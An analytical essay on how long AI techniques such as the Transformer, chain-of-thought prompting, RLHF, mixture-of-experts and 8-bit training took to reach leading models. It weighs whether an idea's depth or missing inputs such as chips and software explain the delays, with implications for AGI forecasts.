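The Transformer is the most obvious problem for the claim that insights are adopted slowly. The paper appeared in June 2017. OpenAI released its first GPT model twelve months later, and Google published BERT sixteen months later, in October 2018. RoPE, a much smaller change, took about as long to reach PaLM.

GPT and BERT used the new network but were trained on different tasks. GPT learned to predict the next token in thousands of unpublished books, and OpenAI then used labelled examples to adjust it for particular tasks. BERT learned to fill in missing tokens from the text on both sides. Both set new records on a range of language tests.

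There is only weak evidence that the Transformer was an old idea that had just become practical. Attention had been available since 2014, and researchers had been training neural networks on graphics chips since before then. Barnett notes that the Transformer's developers used one machine with eight of Nvidia's P100 chips. These were new in 2016, but a slower machine could have run the same experiments in a few weeks. Google researchers had also already used attention without a running summary in 2016, to compare pairs of sentences. The missing step seems to have been deciding to build a whole translation system that way. If so, the field had lacked the idea rather than the means to carry it out, and researchers adopted it soon after it was published.

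The Transformer also required developers to replace their entire network. Xerox took almost eight years to respond to a redesigned copier, but a network is software, and Google released code for the Transformer in the same month as the paper. Researchers could rebuild the whole network without a new factory or supplier. A large redesign therefore need not cause a long delay, at least when nearly all of it is in code.

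### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. In the original version, which Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published in January 2022, the user puts a few examples with intermediate steps in the prompt, and the model imitates the format on a new question.

Writing out the steps helps because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer a long arithmetic problem immediately, it must do all the work within the computation for one token. If it writes down the steps first, it does more computation and can read its earlier results back from the text. On a set of primary-school maths problems, PaLM answered 18 per cent correctly when the examples in its prompt gave only the answers, and 57 per cent when they also showed the steps.

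Chain-of-thought prompting needed no training and no new code. Wei and colleagues tried it on large models that already existed, so there was no lag before its first use. Google used it again in its PaLM report in April 2022, just over two months later. In May, another group found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" gave much of the benefit without any worked examples in the prompt.

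However, the idea of writing out steps was older. Researchers at DeepMind had trained a model to produce written solutions to algebra problems in 2017, and a Google team had taught models to use a "scratchpad" for calculations in 2021. In 2017, at least, the researchers lacked a capable base model. Wei and colleagues found that worked examples gave little or no benefit to small models, and helped reliably only at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 reached that size in mid-2020. The technique therefore came about a year and a half after a large enough model, though nearly five years after the 2017 work.

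It counts as an insight under the definition because it changed which problems people thought a language model could solve, even though it didn't change what developers built or how they trained it. It is also about as small a change as one can make to an AI system, so anyone who thinks an insight must be large will disagree with this classification.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

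Chain-of-thought prompting only makes a model imitate reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains it to reason well. The developer gives the model a problem whose answer software can check, such as a maths question with a known answer or a programming task with tests. The model writes several attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely and the others less likely.

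The version that the Chinese company DeepSeek used compares the attempts with one another. If attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. Each right answer scores 1 and each wrong answer 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right attempts get an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones, without anyone having to write out the correct reasoning.

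If all eight attempts are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in four has a 90 per cent chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while one that solves it one time in a thousand has less than a 1 per cent chance. So the method needs a base model that is already fairly good as a complementary input.

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent model of this kind, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, but gave few details. On a difficult American school mathematics contest, o1 averaged 74 per cent, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12. DeepSeek released R1 with a full description on 20 January 2025. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a base model by reinforcement learning alone, and its score on the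 same contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

The lag depends on what counts as the first description. Reinforcement learning of this general type dates from 1992 or earlier. A closer precursor is STaR, from March 2022, in which a model writes solutions and then trains on those that reach the right answer. o1 came two and a half years after STaR, and DeepSeek followed o1 four months later. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), several other laboratories also produced reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with several times less training compute.

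Compared with the Transformer, this looks more like an old idea that had become workable. Still, it wasn't obvious in 2022 that rewarding final answers would produce long, self-correcting chains of reasoning, and many people were surprised when it did. It counts as an insight under the definition because it gave developers a new training goal. It also came soon after base models were good enough for it to work, although nobody can say exactly when that was.

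### Were these three increments as well?

A defender of the claim can answer that the Transformer rearranged known parts, that chain-of-thought prompting was a trick with the prompt, and that o1 combined a language model with a learning method from the 1990s. On this view, all three are increments, and no conceptual insight since 2017 was adopted quickly.

Insight can be defined this strictly, but the definition must then apply to older ideas too, most of which also have close ancestors or combine known parts. If the Transformer doesn't count because attention existed in 2014, many of the slowly adopted insights that support the original argument don't count either. A defender of the argument would then have few insights left whose adoption could be timed.

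The reply also weakens the argument's second premise, that AGI needs at least one important idea that today's systems lack. In eight years, the Transformer and its descendants went from translating sentences to solving Olympiad problems. If increments achieved that, it is less clear that reaching AGI requires anything more. A defender of the argument can still insist that it does, but needs a separate argument and can no longer cite the shallowness of recent progress as evidence that increments achieve little.

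A better reply is that these were insights, but should be dated from their roots. By that dating, reinforcement learning took more than thirty years to produce o1, and written reasoning took about five years to become useful. The lags were long because the ideas needed capable language models, and they came into use within a few years of those models arriving. Someone who uses these cases to predict a long wait for AGI would have to show that the idea missing for AGI also needs something that isn't available yet.

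I put the most weight on the Transformer because the conditions for it seem to have been in place for some time, and the other two cases depend heavily on the choice of starting point.

### What the fast cases have in common

The lags in the table run from the first public description unless the table gives another starting point.

| Technique | First public description | Documented use in a leading model | Lag |
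|---|---|---|---|
| **Transformer** | June 2017 | GPT, June 2018; BERT, October 2018 | 12 and 16 months |
| **RoPE** | February 2021 (blog); April 2021 (preprint) | PaLM, April 2022 | 14 or 12 months |
| **Chain-of-thought prompting** | January 2022 | Existing models in the same paper; PaLM, April 2022 | None; just over 2 months |
| **FlashAttention** | May 2022 | LLaMA, February 2023 (in part) | 9 months |
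| **Muon** | October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 months |
| **Reinforcement learning on checkable answers** | March 2022 (STaR) | o1, September 2024; DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 30 months to o1; 4 more to R1 |

All six were fairly cheap to try. The published experiments for the Transformer, RoPE and FlashAttention would each have taken less than a week on the hardware that Barnett lists. The only cost of chain-of-thought prompting was running a model. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $294,000, a small sum for a leading laboratory. But that figure leaves out the base model, which cost far more, so the trial was cheap only for a company that had already paid for such a model. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in total, or 100,000 times as many as the Transformer paper.

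Published costs are also generally too low, and an idea that costs little to copy may have cost a lot to find. Barnett says his figures omit failed experiments and later work to confirm that a method works at scale, and Muon shows how much that later work can matter. Epoch AI adds that AI companies spend much of their money on experiments, and that companies with a lot of computing power developed many of the most notable innovations.

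Public code helped in most of the cases. EleutherAI had added RoPE to four code libraries by the day of the preprint, and PyTorch users could use FlashAttention without understanding how it worked. But knowing that something works can be nearly as useful as having the code. Competitors caught up with o1 within months, although it had no public code and hardly any public description. Epoch AI compares this with the four-minute mile, where one runner's success convinced others that it was possible. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release despite limited information.

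Developers could also get a clear test result for each technique quickly, without waiting years to see whether it was useful in the real world. They could compare two error curves for RoPE, time two programs for FlashAttention, and count correct answers for chain-of-thought prompting and o1.

These features don't guarantee adoption. The approximate forms of attention were also easy to test, but most were never widely adopted. EleutherAI complained in 2021 that a huge number of papers claimed to improve the Transformer, but very few of the improvements worked across different tasks and code. We can't tell from six successes, chosen partly for their speed, how often such techniques succeed or what share of insights spread quickly. But the six do show that small changes and deep ones can spread at similar speeds when developers already have what they need to test them.

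## Were the slowly adopted techniques deeper ideas, or were they waiting for something?

Other techniques published since 2017 took two and a half to five years to reach leading models, compared with about one year for RoPE, FlashAttention and Muon. The slower group includes multi-query attention, 8-bit floating-point training, sparse mixture-of-experts layers, learning from human preferences, and two related substitutes for ordinary attention, linear attention and state-space models. If depth caused the delays, the shallow techniques in this group should have spread quickly. If the delays came from missing inputs, each technique should have caught on soon after the last of its inputs became available.

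The second possibility calls for a different measure, the lag after readiness, which is the time from the arrival of the last missing complementary input to adoption. This measure is easy to abuse, because anyone who looks back for the last helpful event before a technique caught on will find a recent one and so get a short lag. The scoring guide's rule reduces this problem by counting an input as missing only if an informed reader could have named it when the paper appeared. Some of these cases meet the rule much better than others.

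None of these techniques is ten years old yet, so none can count as "slow" by the original table's definition. But their dates are well documented, and one pair comes close to a controlled comparison.

### The same idea, slow and then fast

When a language model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory to avoid recomputing them. The chip must read this entire store, called the key-value cache, to produce each new token. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (Shazeer, 2019) proposed multi-query attention, in which all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values instead of each having its own. In the paper's code, the change amounts to deleting the letter "h", for heads, wherever it applies to keys or values.

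Shazeer tested multi-query attention on a translation model with 211 million parameters. The time to generate a token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, and the translation score fell from 26.7 to 26.5. In a separate test, a language model became slightly worse at predicting text. Each model took two or three hours to train on a small cluster. Like the techniques that spread within a year, multi-query attention was a small change that could be tested quickly and with little compute.

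Yet the method took 29 months, from November 2019 to April 2022, to reach Google's PaLM. *Transformer models* lists it among PaLM's features. Meta's first LLaMA model, released in 2023, still didn't use it.

*GQA*, by Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), followed in May 2023 with grouped-query attention, which gives each group of heads its own keys and values. Meta used it in the largest Llama 2 model, released two months later.

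The two methods change the same component for the same purpose, so a difference in depth can't explain why one took 29 months and the other took two. A better explanation starts with the size of the cache. For each token,

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. A model with 80 layers, 64 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 16-bit (two-byte) numbers needs 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes, or about 2.6 MB, per token. With 8 key-value heads, it needs about 0.33 MB.

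The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads. A conversation of 4,096 tokens would take up 10.7 GB with the original attention and 1.3 GB with grouped-query attention. On a server with eight 80 GB chips, the parameters occupy about 140 GB, which leaves about 500 GB for conversations. That space could hold about 46 conversations of this length with the original attention and about 370 with grouped-query attention.

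In 2019, there was much less memory to save. The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and could read 1,024 tokens, so its cache for one text took up at most about 0.3 GB, a tenth of the space its parameters needed. Hardly anyone was running such models for large numbers of users. By 2022, the cache's memory use was hard to ignore. Pope, Douglas and colleagues calculated in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) that a model with over 500 billion parameters and ordinary attention would need a 3 TB cache to handle 512 texts of 2,048 tokens at once, three times the memory its parameters need. At about the same time, DeepMind adopted multi-query attention for AlphaCode, which solved programming problems by generating huge numbers of candidate programs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) lists designs that make sampling more efficient as essential to its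 performance.

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a similar explanation for why developers were late to correct an error in how they balanced model size against data. Byrnes argues that the error mattered little until training runs became huge.

Multi-query attention also needed new software. Developers usually split a large model across chips by giving each chip some of the heads. If there is only one key-value head, every chip needs a copy of it, so much of the memory saving disappears. Pope and colleagues instead stored the cache for different texts on different chips, which let the model handle texts up to 32 times as long.

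In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) had the same problem with servers of eight chips. Eight copies of one key-value head use as much memory as eight different heads, so grouped-query attention needed no more memory on these servers than multi-query attention. They compared the designs in models with 30 billion parameters, each trained on 150 billion tokens. Grouped-query attention did about as well as the original design on most tasks and better than multi-query attention on average.

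The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the later method was also better. In tests by Ainslie and colleagues, a large model took 1.51 seconds per sample with the original attention, 0.24 with multi-query attention and 0.28 with grouped-query attention using eight groups. The average scores were 47.2, 46.6 and 47.1 respectively. Ainslie and colleagues also trained models from scratch with multi-query attention, but these were unstable and broke down when fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. Someone who thinks ideas mature slowly could therefore argue that multi-query attention was an immature idea and grouped-query attention its mature form.

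However, PaLM and AlphaCode used the 2019 version a year before the improvement existed. The improvement was to choose a number of key-value heads between one and the maximum, which would hardly have taken years to work out. Meta may also have settled on the design before the paper came out, since Ainslie and colleagues mention that another researcher had developed it independently. In that case the true lag was longer than two months, but probably not by enough to remove the contrast.

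The readiness date for multi-query attention is less certain. If large models were ready for it when OpenAI began offering GPT-3 as a service in mid-2020, the lag after readiness is about 22 months. If the cache became a serious problem only at PaLM's scale, the lag is close to zero. The missing input was at least foreseeable, since Shazeer recommended his method in 2019 for applications where generation speed is critical.

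### Waiting for a chip

Training in 8-bit floating point means using 8 bits, instead of the usual 16 or 32, to store many of the numbers in a network. This saves memory, and a suitable chip can multiply the numbers faster. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. The format that IBM researchers used in December 2018 has one bit for the sign, five for the scale and two for the fraction. Between 1 and 2, it can represent only 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, so adding 0.1 to 1 and rounding to the nearest value gives 1 again. Since training consists of many tiny adjustments, such losses can stop a network from learning.

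The IBM group multiplied in 8 bits but added the products in 16 bits, in short blocks, so that small numbers weren't lost when added to a large total. It also kept the parameters in 16 bits and rounded them up or down at random when updating them. If 1.1 has to become either 1 or 1.25, random rounding picks 1.25 four times in ten and 1 the other six, so the average is still 1.1. With these methods, 8-bit training came close to the accuracy of ordinary training on image and speech tasks.

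The widely used training chips of 2018 had no circuits for 8-bit floating-point multiplication, so the IBM researchers simulated the arithmetic. The simulation showed that the arithmetic worked, but it didn't make training faster. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in October 2022, was the first widely used chip to support the format, and it performed 8-bit operations at up to twice its 16-bit speed. In November 2023, 59 months after the IBM paper and 13 months after the H100 began shipping, the start-up Inflection announced that it had trained its leading model, Inflection-2, on 5,000 H100s with a mixture of 8-bit and higher-precision numbers.

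DeepSeek-V3 followed in December 2024, with a much fuller public description. DeepSeek had to give small blocks of numbers their own scales. The chip's fast 8-bit circuits also lost too much precision when adding, so DeepSeek had to regularly move running totals to more precise circuits. Other developers were more cautious, and Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic in 2024. 8-bit training was therefore not universal even after the chip made it practical.

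In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had the standard training algorithm and had used it on networks for recognising images. But ordinary processors were bad at many simultaneous multiplications. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to be good at them. Hooker writes that Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 for a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

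Hooker also warned that as chips become more specialised, it gets harder to pursue ideas that don't suit them. Her argument is hard to disprove, because anyone who likes a neglected method can say that it never had the right chip, and a method that fails on every chip may simply be bad. The argument is much more convincing when someone names the missing hardware in advance and the method succeeds once that hardware arrives. 8-bit training fits this pattern well, because the IBM researchers presented their results as a basis for new training hardware.

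Even here, the missing input depended partly on the idea. Nvidia had more reason to build 8-bit circuits once researchers had shown that networks could learn with them. Part of the 59 months may therefore have gone into persuading a chip maker to build them, and designing and manufacturing a chip then takes years.

### Software for mixture-of-experts

Multi-query attention and 8-bit training are both increments. Sparse mixture-of-experts is closer to the border, because it separates how much a model can store from how much it computes for each token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, described the modern version in January 2017. A small gating network scores the experts for each token, keeps the best *k* and turns their scores into weights that sum to one. The output is

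*y* = Σ *G*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*)

where *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the output of expert *i* and *G*ᵢ(*x*) is its weight. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the gate keeps two. Their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The other two experts get a weight of zero, so the computer can skip them.

Shazeer and colleagues listed several reasons why earlier attempts to activate only part of a network had disappointing results. Chips were much faster at arithmetic than at choosing between alternatives, and the connections between chips were slow. The gate, which selects the parts of the network (called experts) to activate, tended to favour a few of them. Those experts then learned faster, so the gate selected them even more often. Researchers had also worked mostly with image collections too small to train so many parameters.

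Another problem was that each expert received too few tokens at a time. If a batch has *b* tokens and each token goes to *k* of *n* experts, an expert receives about *kb*/*n* tokens. With 1,024 tokens and 4 of 256 experts, that is 16, too few to use a chip efficiently. Shazeer and colleagues pooled the tokens from all the chips, so with 32 chips, each expert would receive about 512.

To stop the gate from giving most of the weight to a few experts, they added a penalty to the training error. They summed the weights that each expert received over a batch, divided the standard deviation of these sums by their mean, squared the result, and multiplied it by an adjustable constant. If four experts each receive a total weight of 10, the penalty is 0. If one receives 40 and the rest receive nothing, it is 3 times the constant.

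"Outrageously Large Neural Networks" (January 2017) described a mixture-of-experts model that beat the best published result on a standard language test with 6 per cent of the computation. It also reported layers with up to 137 billion parameters and said that a trillion should be possible with more hardware. Google reached a trillion four years later, with the Switch Transformer in January 2021. Byrnes now estimates that mixture-of-experts makes models two or three times as efficient.

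It isn't obvious what delayed the technique. Shazeer and colleagues thought they had dealt with all the obstacles on their list, but "Switch Transformers" still blamed complexity, communication overhead and unstable training for the slow adoption. The 2017 design also sat between recurrent layers, which read text one token at a time and which the Transformer began to displace a few months later. In June 2020, Google published GShard, software that spread Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers across thousands of chips, and used it to train a translation model with 600 billion parameters. The Switch Transformer appeared seven months later and simplified the gate by sending each token to only one expert.

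If GShard was the last missing input, mixture-of-experts was adopted soon after everything it needed was available. But GShard was itself a mixture-of-experts project. People who wanted to use the technique had to write the missing software themselves, whereas the graphics chips that neural networks needed came from another field. Writing that kind of software could reasonably count as an idea maturing.

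The end point is also debatable, because the Switch Transformer was a research model. One of the first flagship commercial models whose developer confirmed the design was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in February 2024. That was seven years after the paper and nearly four after GShard. Cost may explain some of the delay. All the experts have to be in memory even though each token uses only a few, so the design is most economical when a developer serves many users at once. Still, mixture-of-experts supports the waiting explanation less clearly than 8-bit training does.

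### A training goal waits for a language model

Learning from human preferences is an insight under the definition, because it changed what developers train a model to do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. It appeared in June 2017, the same month as the Transformer.

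In their experiments, a person watched two clips of a simulated robot or video game, each a second or two long, and chose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. If it gives the clips total rewards *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

If the predicted rewards are 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is about 73 per cent. If the person prefers the second clip, training lowers the first clip's predicted reward and raises the second's. At the same time, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot or game player to earn high predicted rewards.

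People took three to five seconds over a typical comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots learned most of the standard exercises, and one learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. Learning from human ratings was already an active topic by 2011, and Christiano and colleagues saw their main contribution as making it work with deep networks and harder tasks.

The famous application to language came almost five years later, in March 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to some prompts and ranked the model's answers to others. In 85 per cent of comparisons, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answer to GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues describe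 their work as "a direct application" of the earlier method to a broad range of language tasks.

That description suggests that the idea was already good enough in 2017 but needed a capable language model. OpenAI researchers kept trying it as models improved. They applied it to GPT-2 in September 2019, seven months after announcing that model, and to larger models that summarised text in 2020. InstructGPT followed about 21 months after GPT-3's release in mid-2020.

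However, model size alone can't have been what was missing. People also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The largest GPT-2 was already bigger than that InstructGPT in 2019, although it had learned from much less text.

Another missing input may have been a record of what people wanted to ask. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write the first ones. Most of the later prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT. OpenAI could hardly have collected those prompts before it offered a language model to the public.

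The case for waiting is weak under the scoring rule. In June 2017, even an informed reader would have struggled to name a general-purpose language model as the missing input, because the first GPT was still a year away. The main evidence for waiting is that the method changed little between the backflip experiment and InstructGPT.

### Linear attention and state-space models

By contrast, the substitutes for attention changed a great deal before they reached leading models. In June 2020, Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed a form of linear attention, whose cost grows in proportion to the length of the text and not to its square. It replaces the usual match between a query *q* and a key *k* with a product of two parts, φ(*q*) and φ(*k*), where φ is a simple function that keeps the numbers positive. The query part can then come outside the sum:

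output = φ(*q*)ᵀ*S* / φ(*q*)ᵀ*z*, where *S* = Σ φ(*k*)*v*ᵀ and *z* = Σ φ(*k*)

The sums run over all tokens so far, so the model can add each new token's terms to *S* and *z* without reusing the old keys and values. With a head size of 128, *S* contains 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. An ordinary attention head stores 256 numbers per token, so its cache is the same size as *S* after 64 tokens and a thousand times as large after 64,000.

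But *S* has to hold the whole text in a fixed space. As more tokens go in, the entries blur together, and the model becomes bad at recalling exact details such as a telephone number from an earlier page.

State-space models come from control engineering, where similar equations go back to about 1960. In October 2021, Albert Gu and colleagues published a version for deep networks called S4. In its simplest form, it updates a hidden state *h* with each input *x* and reads off an output *y*:

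*h*ₜ = *A* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *B* *x*ₜ, *y*ₜ = *C* *h*ₜ

In S4, *A*, *B* and *C* are the same for every token. This lets a chip process a whole text in parallel during training, but it also prevents the model from storing important words and ignoring the rest. Gu and Tri Dao, who had led the work on FlashAttention, solved this in December 2023 with Mamba, in which the update depends on the token. That ruled out S4's fast method of calculation, so they wrote special code to keep Mamba efficient on Nvidia's chips.

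Both designs bring back the running summary that the Transformer had removed, in a form that chips can train efficiently. The first large models to use them kept some ordinary attention. MiniMax-01, a Chinese model with 456 billion parameters, came out in January 2025 with seven linear layers for every ordinary attention layer. In May 2025, Tencent described Hunyuan-TurboS, a model with 560 billion parameters that combines attention with Mamba-2 layers. In September 2025, Alibaba used three linear layers for every ordinary one in Qwen3-Next, and it kept the approach for its much larger Qwen3.5 in February 2026.

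These designs became more useful after o1 appeared in 2024, because models that reason at length write far more text than earlier ones did, which makes efficient generation more important. But the designs also needed repairs that nobody in 2020 could have fully listed. Alibaba's version, for example, uses the delta rule, which checks what the stored table already returns for a key and corrects only the difference. Researchers had applied this rule to linear attention in 2021, but they had no efficient way to train it on long texts until 2024.

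Ordinary attention also kept improving. FlashAttention made it faster and grouped-query attention shrank its cache, so linear attention had to beat a stronger baseline every year. This kind of delay has little to do with an idea's depth or with missing inputs. A new idea can be sound, understood and easy to run, and still not offer enough improvement to justify switching.

It is still uncertain whether the new designs will replace ordinary attention. MiniMax went back to ordinary attention for its M2 model in October 2025, saying that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning had shown up only in larger models and that the software for linear attention was still immature. Of the slow cases, this one best supports the view that deeper ideas need time to mature.

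### How long did they take once they were ready?

The table gives a plausible readiness date for each technique. The last column shows whether an informed reader could have named the missing input at the start.

| Technique | First description | First documented use in a leading model | Lag | Last missing input | Lag after readiness | Foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Multi-query attention** | November 2019 | PaLM, April 2022 | 29 months | Large models with many users, mid-2020 or later | 22 months or less | Yes |
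| **Grouped-query attention** | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 months | None | 2 months | Not applicable |
| **8-bit training** | December 2018 | Inflection-2, November 2023 | 59 months | H100 chip, October 2022 | 13 months | Yes |
| **Mixture-of-experts** | January 2017 | Switch Transformer, January 2021 | 48 months | GShard software, June 2020 | 7 months | Partly |
| **Human preferences** | June 2017 | InstructGPT, March 2022 | 57 months | GPT-3 and its users, mid-2020 | 21 months | No |
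| **Linear attention** | June 2020 | MiniMax-01, January 2025 | 55 months | Faster code, January 2024 | 12 months | Partly |
| **State-space models** | October 2021 | Hunyuan-TurboS, May 2025 | 43 months | Mamba-2, May 2024 | 12 months | No |

The lags after readiness are all under two years, much like those of the techniques that spread quickly. The waiting explanation predicts this, but I chose most of the readiness dates with hindsight, which weakens the evidence. Different dates could add years to the lags. If Shazeer and colleagues were right in 2017 that only scale was missing, mixture-of-experts may have been ready several years before GShard. Mamba-2 was a new version of the idea itself, so it may not count as an input.

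Multi-query attention and 8-bit training are the clearest cases of techniques that were waiting for something, and they are also the two shallowest. An idea can therefore be delayed for years just because something it needs is missing, even if the idea isn't deep. But we can't conclude from these two cases that missing inputs were the only reason the deeper techniques were adopted slowly.

### Wissner-Gross's datasets

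Wissner-Gross made the same kind of argument in 2016 about older breakthroughs. For each, he compared the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset. Edge published his examples, which give the following results.

| Breakthrough | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| **Speech recognition, 1994** | 10 | 3 |
| **Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997** | 14 | 6 |
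| **Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005** | 17 | 0 |
| **IBM Watson's *Jeopardy!* victory, 2011** | 20 | 1 |
| **GoogLeNet's image recognition, 2014** | 25 | 4 |
| **DeepMind's Atari player, 2015** | 23 | 2 |
| **Average** | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggested that the algorithms had already been published and the field lacked the right datasets. If so, the eighteen years measure how long the field took to produce the data, and would be a poor guide to how long an idea takes to be adopted when its data already exists.

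The sample is small and hand-picked. He took "the most publicized" advances, so the list leaves out datasets that led to nothing and algorithms that worked immediately. He also dated algorithms from an ancestor of the method in use, but usually dated datasets from their latest version. For Watson, he dated the algorithm from a 1991 paper on mixture-of-experts. The dataset was a collection of documents, including Wikipedia, and he dated it from an update the year before Watson's success, although Wikipedia was ten years old by then. Dating both algorithms and datasets from their origins would narrow the gap.

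A new dataset also may not have caused the breakthrough that followed it. Researchers often build a dataset when they think a problem is nearly within reach, and they replace test sets that have become too easy for current systems. The table leaves out hardware, although GoogLeNet depended on a great deal of computing power that didn't exist when its algorithm was new.

His forecast was partly right. He thought that, with the right data, the algorithms and hardware of 2016 might be enough for machines to write long creative works and complete standard examinations within a few years. Machines can now do both, but the systems that did it were Transformers, which appeared in 2017. Data was important, but in this case the field also needed a new idea.

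### Is needing many inputs a kind of depth?

A defender of the claim might say that depth and missing inputs shouldn't be separated, because people have to develop new chips, data and software for a deep idea, while a shallow change can use what the existing system already has. On this view, depth causes delay by requiring new inputs, so a measure that subtracts the wait for them also subtracts the effect of depth. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account of general purpose technologies, which depend on further inventions by their users, lends this some support.

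I think this is partly right. Deep ideas may well need more new inputs on average, and a forecaster who expects an idea to need several should expect a long lag, whatever the cause. But depth and the need for new inputs don't always go together. Training in 8 bits is a shallow idea that needed a new chip, while the Transformer changed the whole network and ran on hardware that Google already had. Defining depth as the need for many inputs would make 8-bit training deep and the Transformer shallow, and nobody who says that AGI needs a deep new idea means depth in that sense.

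The definition would also help little with forecasting, because nobody could tell whether the idea missing for AGI was deep without first working out what else it would need.

If a technique was waiting for some input, several developers should have adopted something close to the original version soon after the input arrived. If the idea itself was still maturing, they should have adopted a version that differs a lot from the original, and adoption should have followed improvements to the idea more closely than outside events. Multi-query attention and human preferences mostly fit the first pattern, and linear attention largely fits the second. Mixture-of-experts and 8-bit training are in between, because their developers kept the main idea but had to solve practical problems.

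A more direct test would be to run each method exactly as its first paper described it, but with today's chips, data and base models. If the original did nearly as well as the current version, it was waiting for those resources. If it did much worse, the method itself needed more development. Small versions of this test would be cheap, but MiniMax found some of the problems with linear attention only in large models, so a convincing test of the deeper ideas could cost as much as training a leading model.

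## Did a few deep ideas produce most of the gains?

The dates show how quickly developers adopted each technique, but not how much it helped. The quick spread of small improvements would be a poor basis for predicting when AGI will arrive if a few insights produced nearly all the progress. But if small improvements produced most of it, developers might be able to reach AGI without another insight.

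### How a gain can grow with scale

The compute-equivalent gain, *f*(*C*), is the factor by which a new method reduces the training compute needed to match the performance an old method reaches with *C* FLOPs. If the old method needs 10²¹ FLOPs and the new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is 5.

Most earlier work treated the gain as a fixed number for each method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues write the gain as a function of *C* because a method can save a much larger share of compute in a big model than in a small one.

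In these comparisons, performance usually means loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. As training compute grows, the loss falls towards a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly. The distance above the floor roughly follows a power law. Suppose it is *a*/*C*ᵐ for the old method and *b*/*C*ⁿ for the new one. Working out how much compute the new method needs to match the old one gives

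*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/*n*) × *C*^(1 − *m*/*n*)

If *m* and *n* are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If *n* is larger than *m*, the gain grows with scale. For example, if *m* is 0.06, *n* is 0.08 and the two methods perform equally well at 10¹² FLOPs, the gain is 10 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, 100 at 10²⁰ and 1,000 at 10²⁴, although nobody has improved either method. A researcher who compared them at 10¹² FLOPs would see no reason to switch.

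### Where did a 22,000-fold gain come from?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated total progress from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a formula for the loss of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the floor, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token more useful by a fixed percentage every year. On this assumption, they estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval: roughly 5 to 14 months). Gundlach and colleagues put the total reduction in compute between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

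However, growth in compute can look like new ideas under this method. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes imagines that developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold with scale, the method would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though no algorithm had improved.

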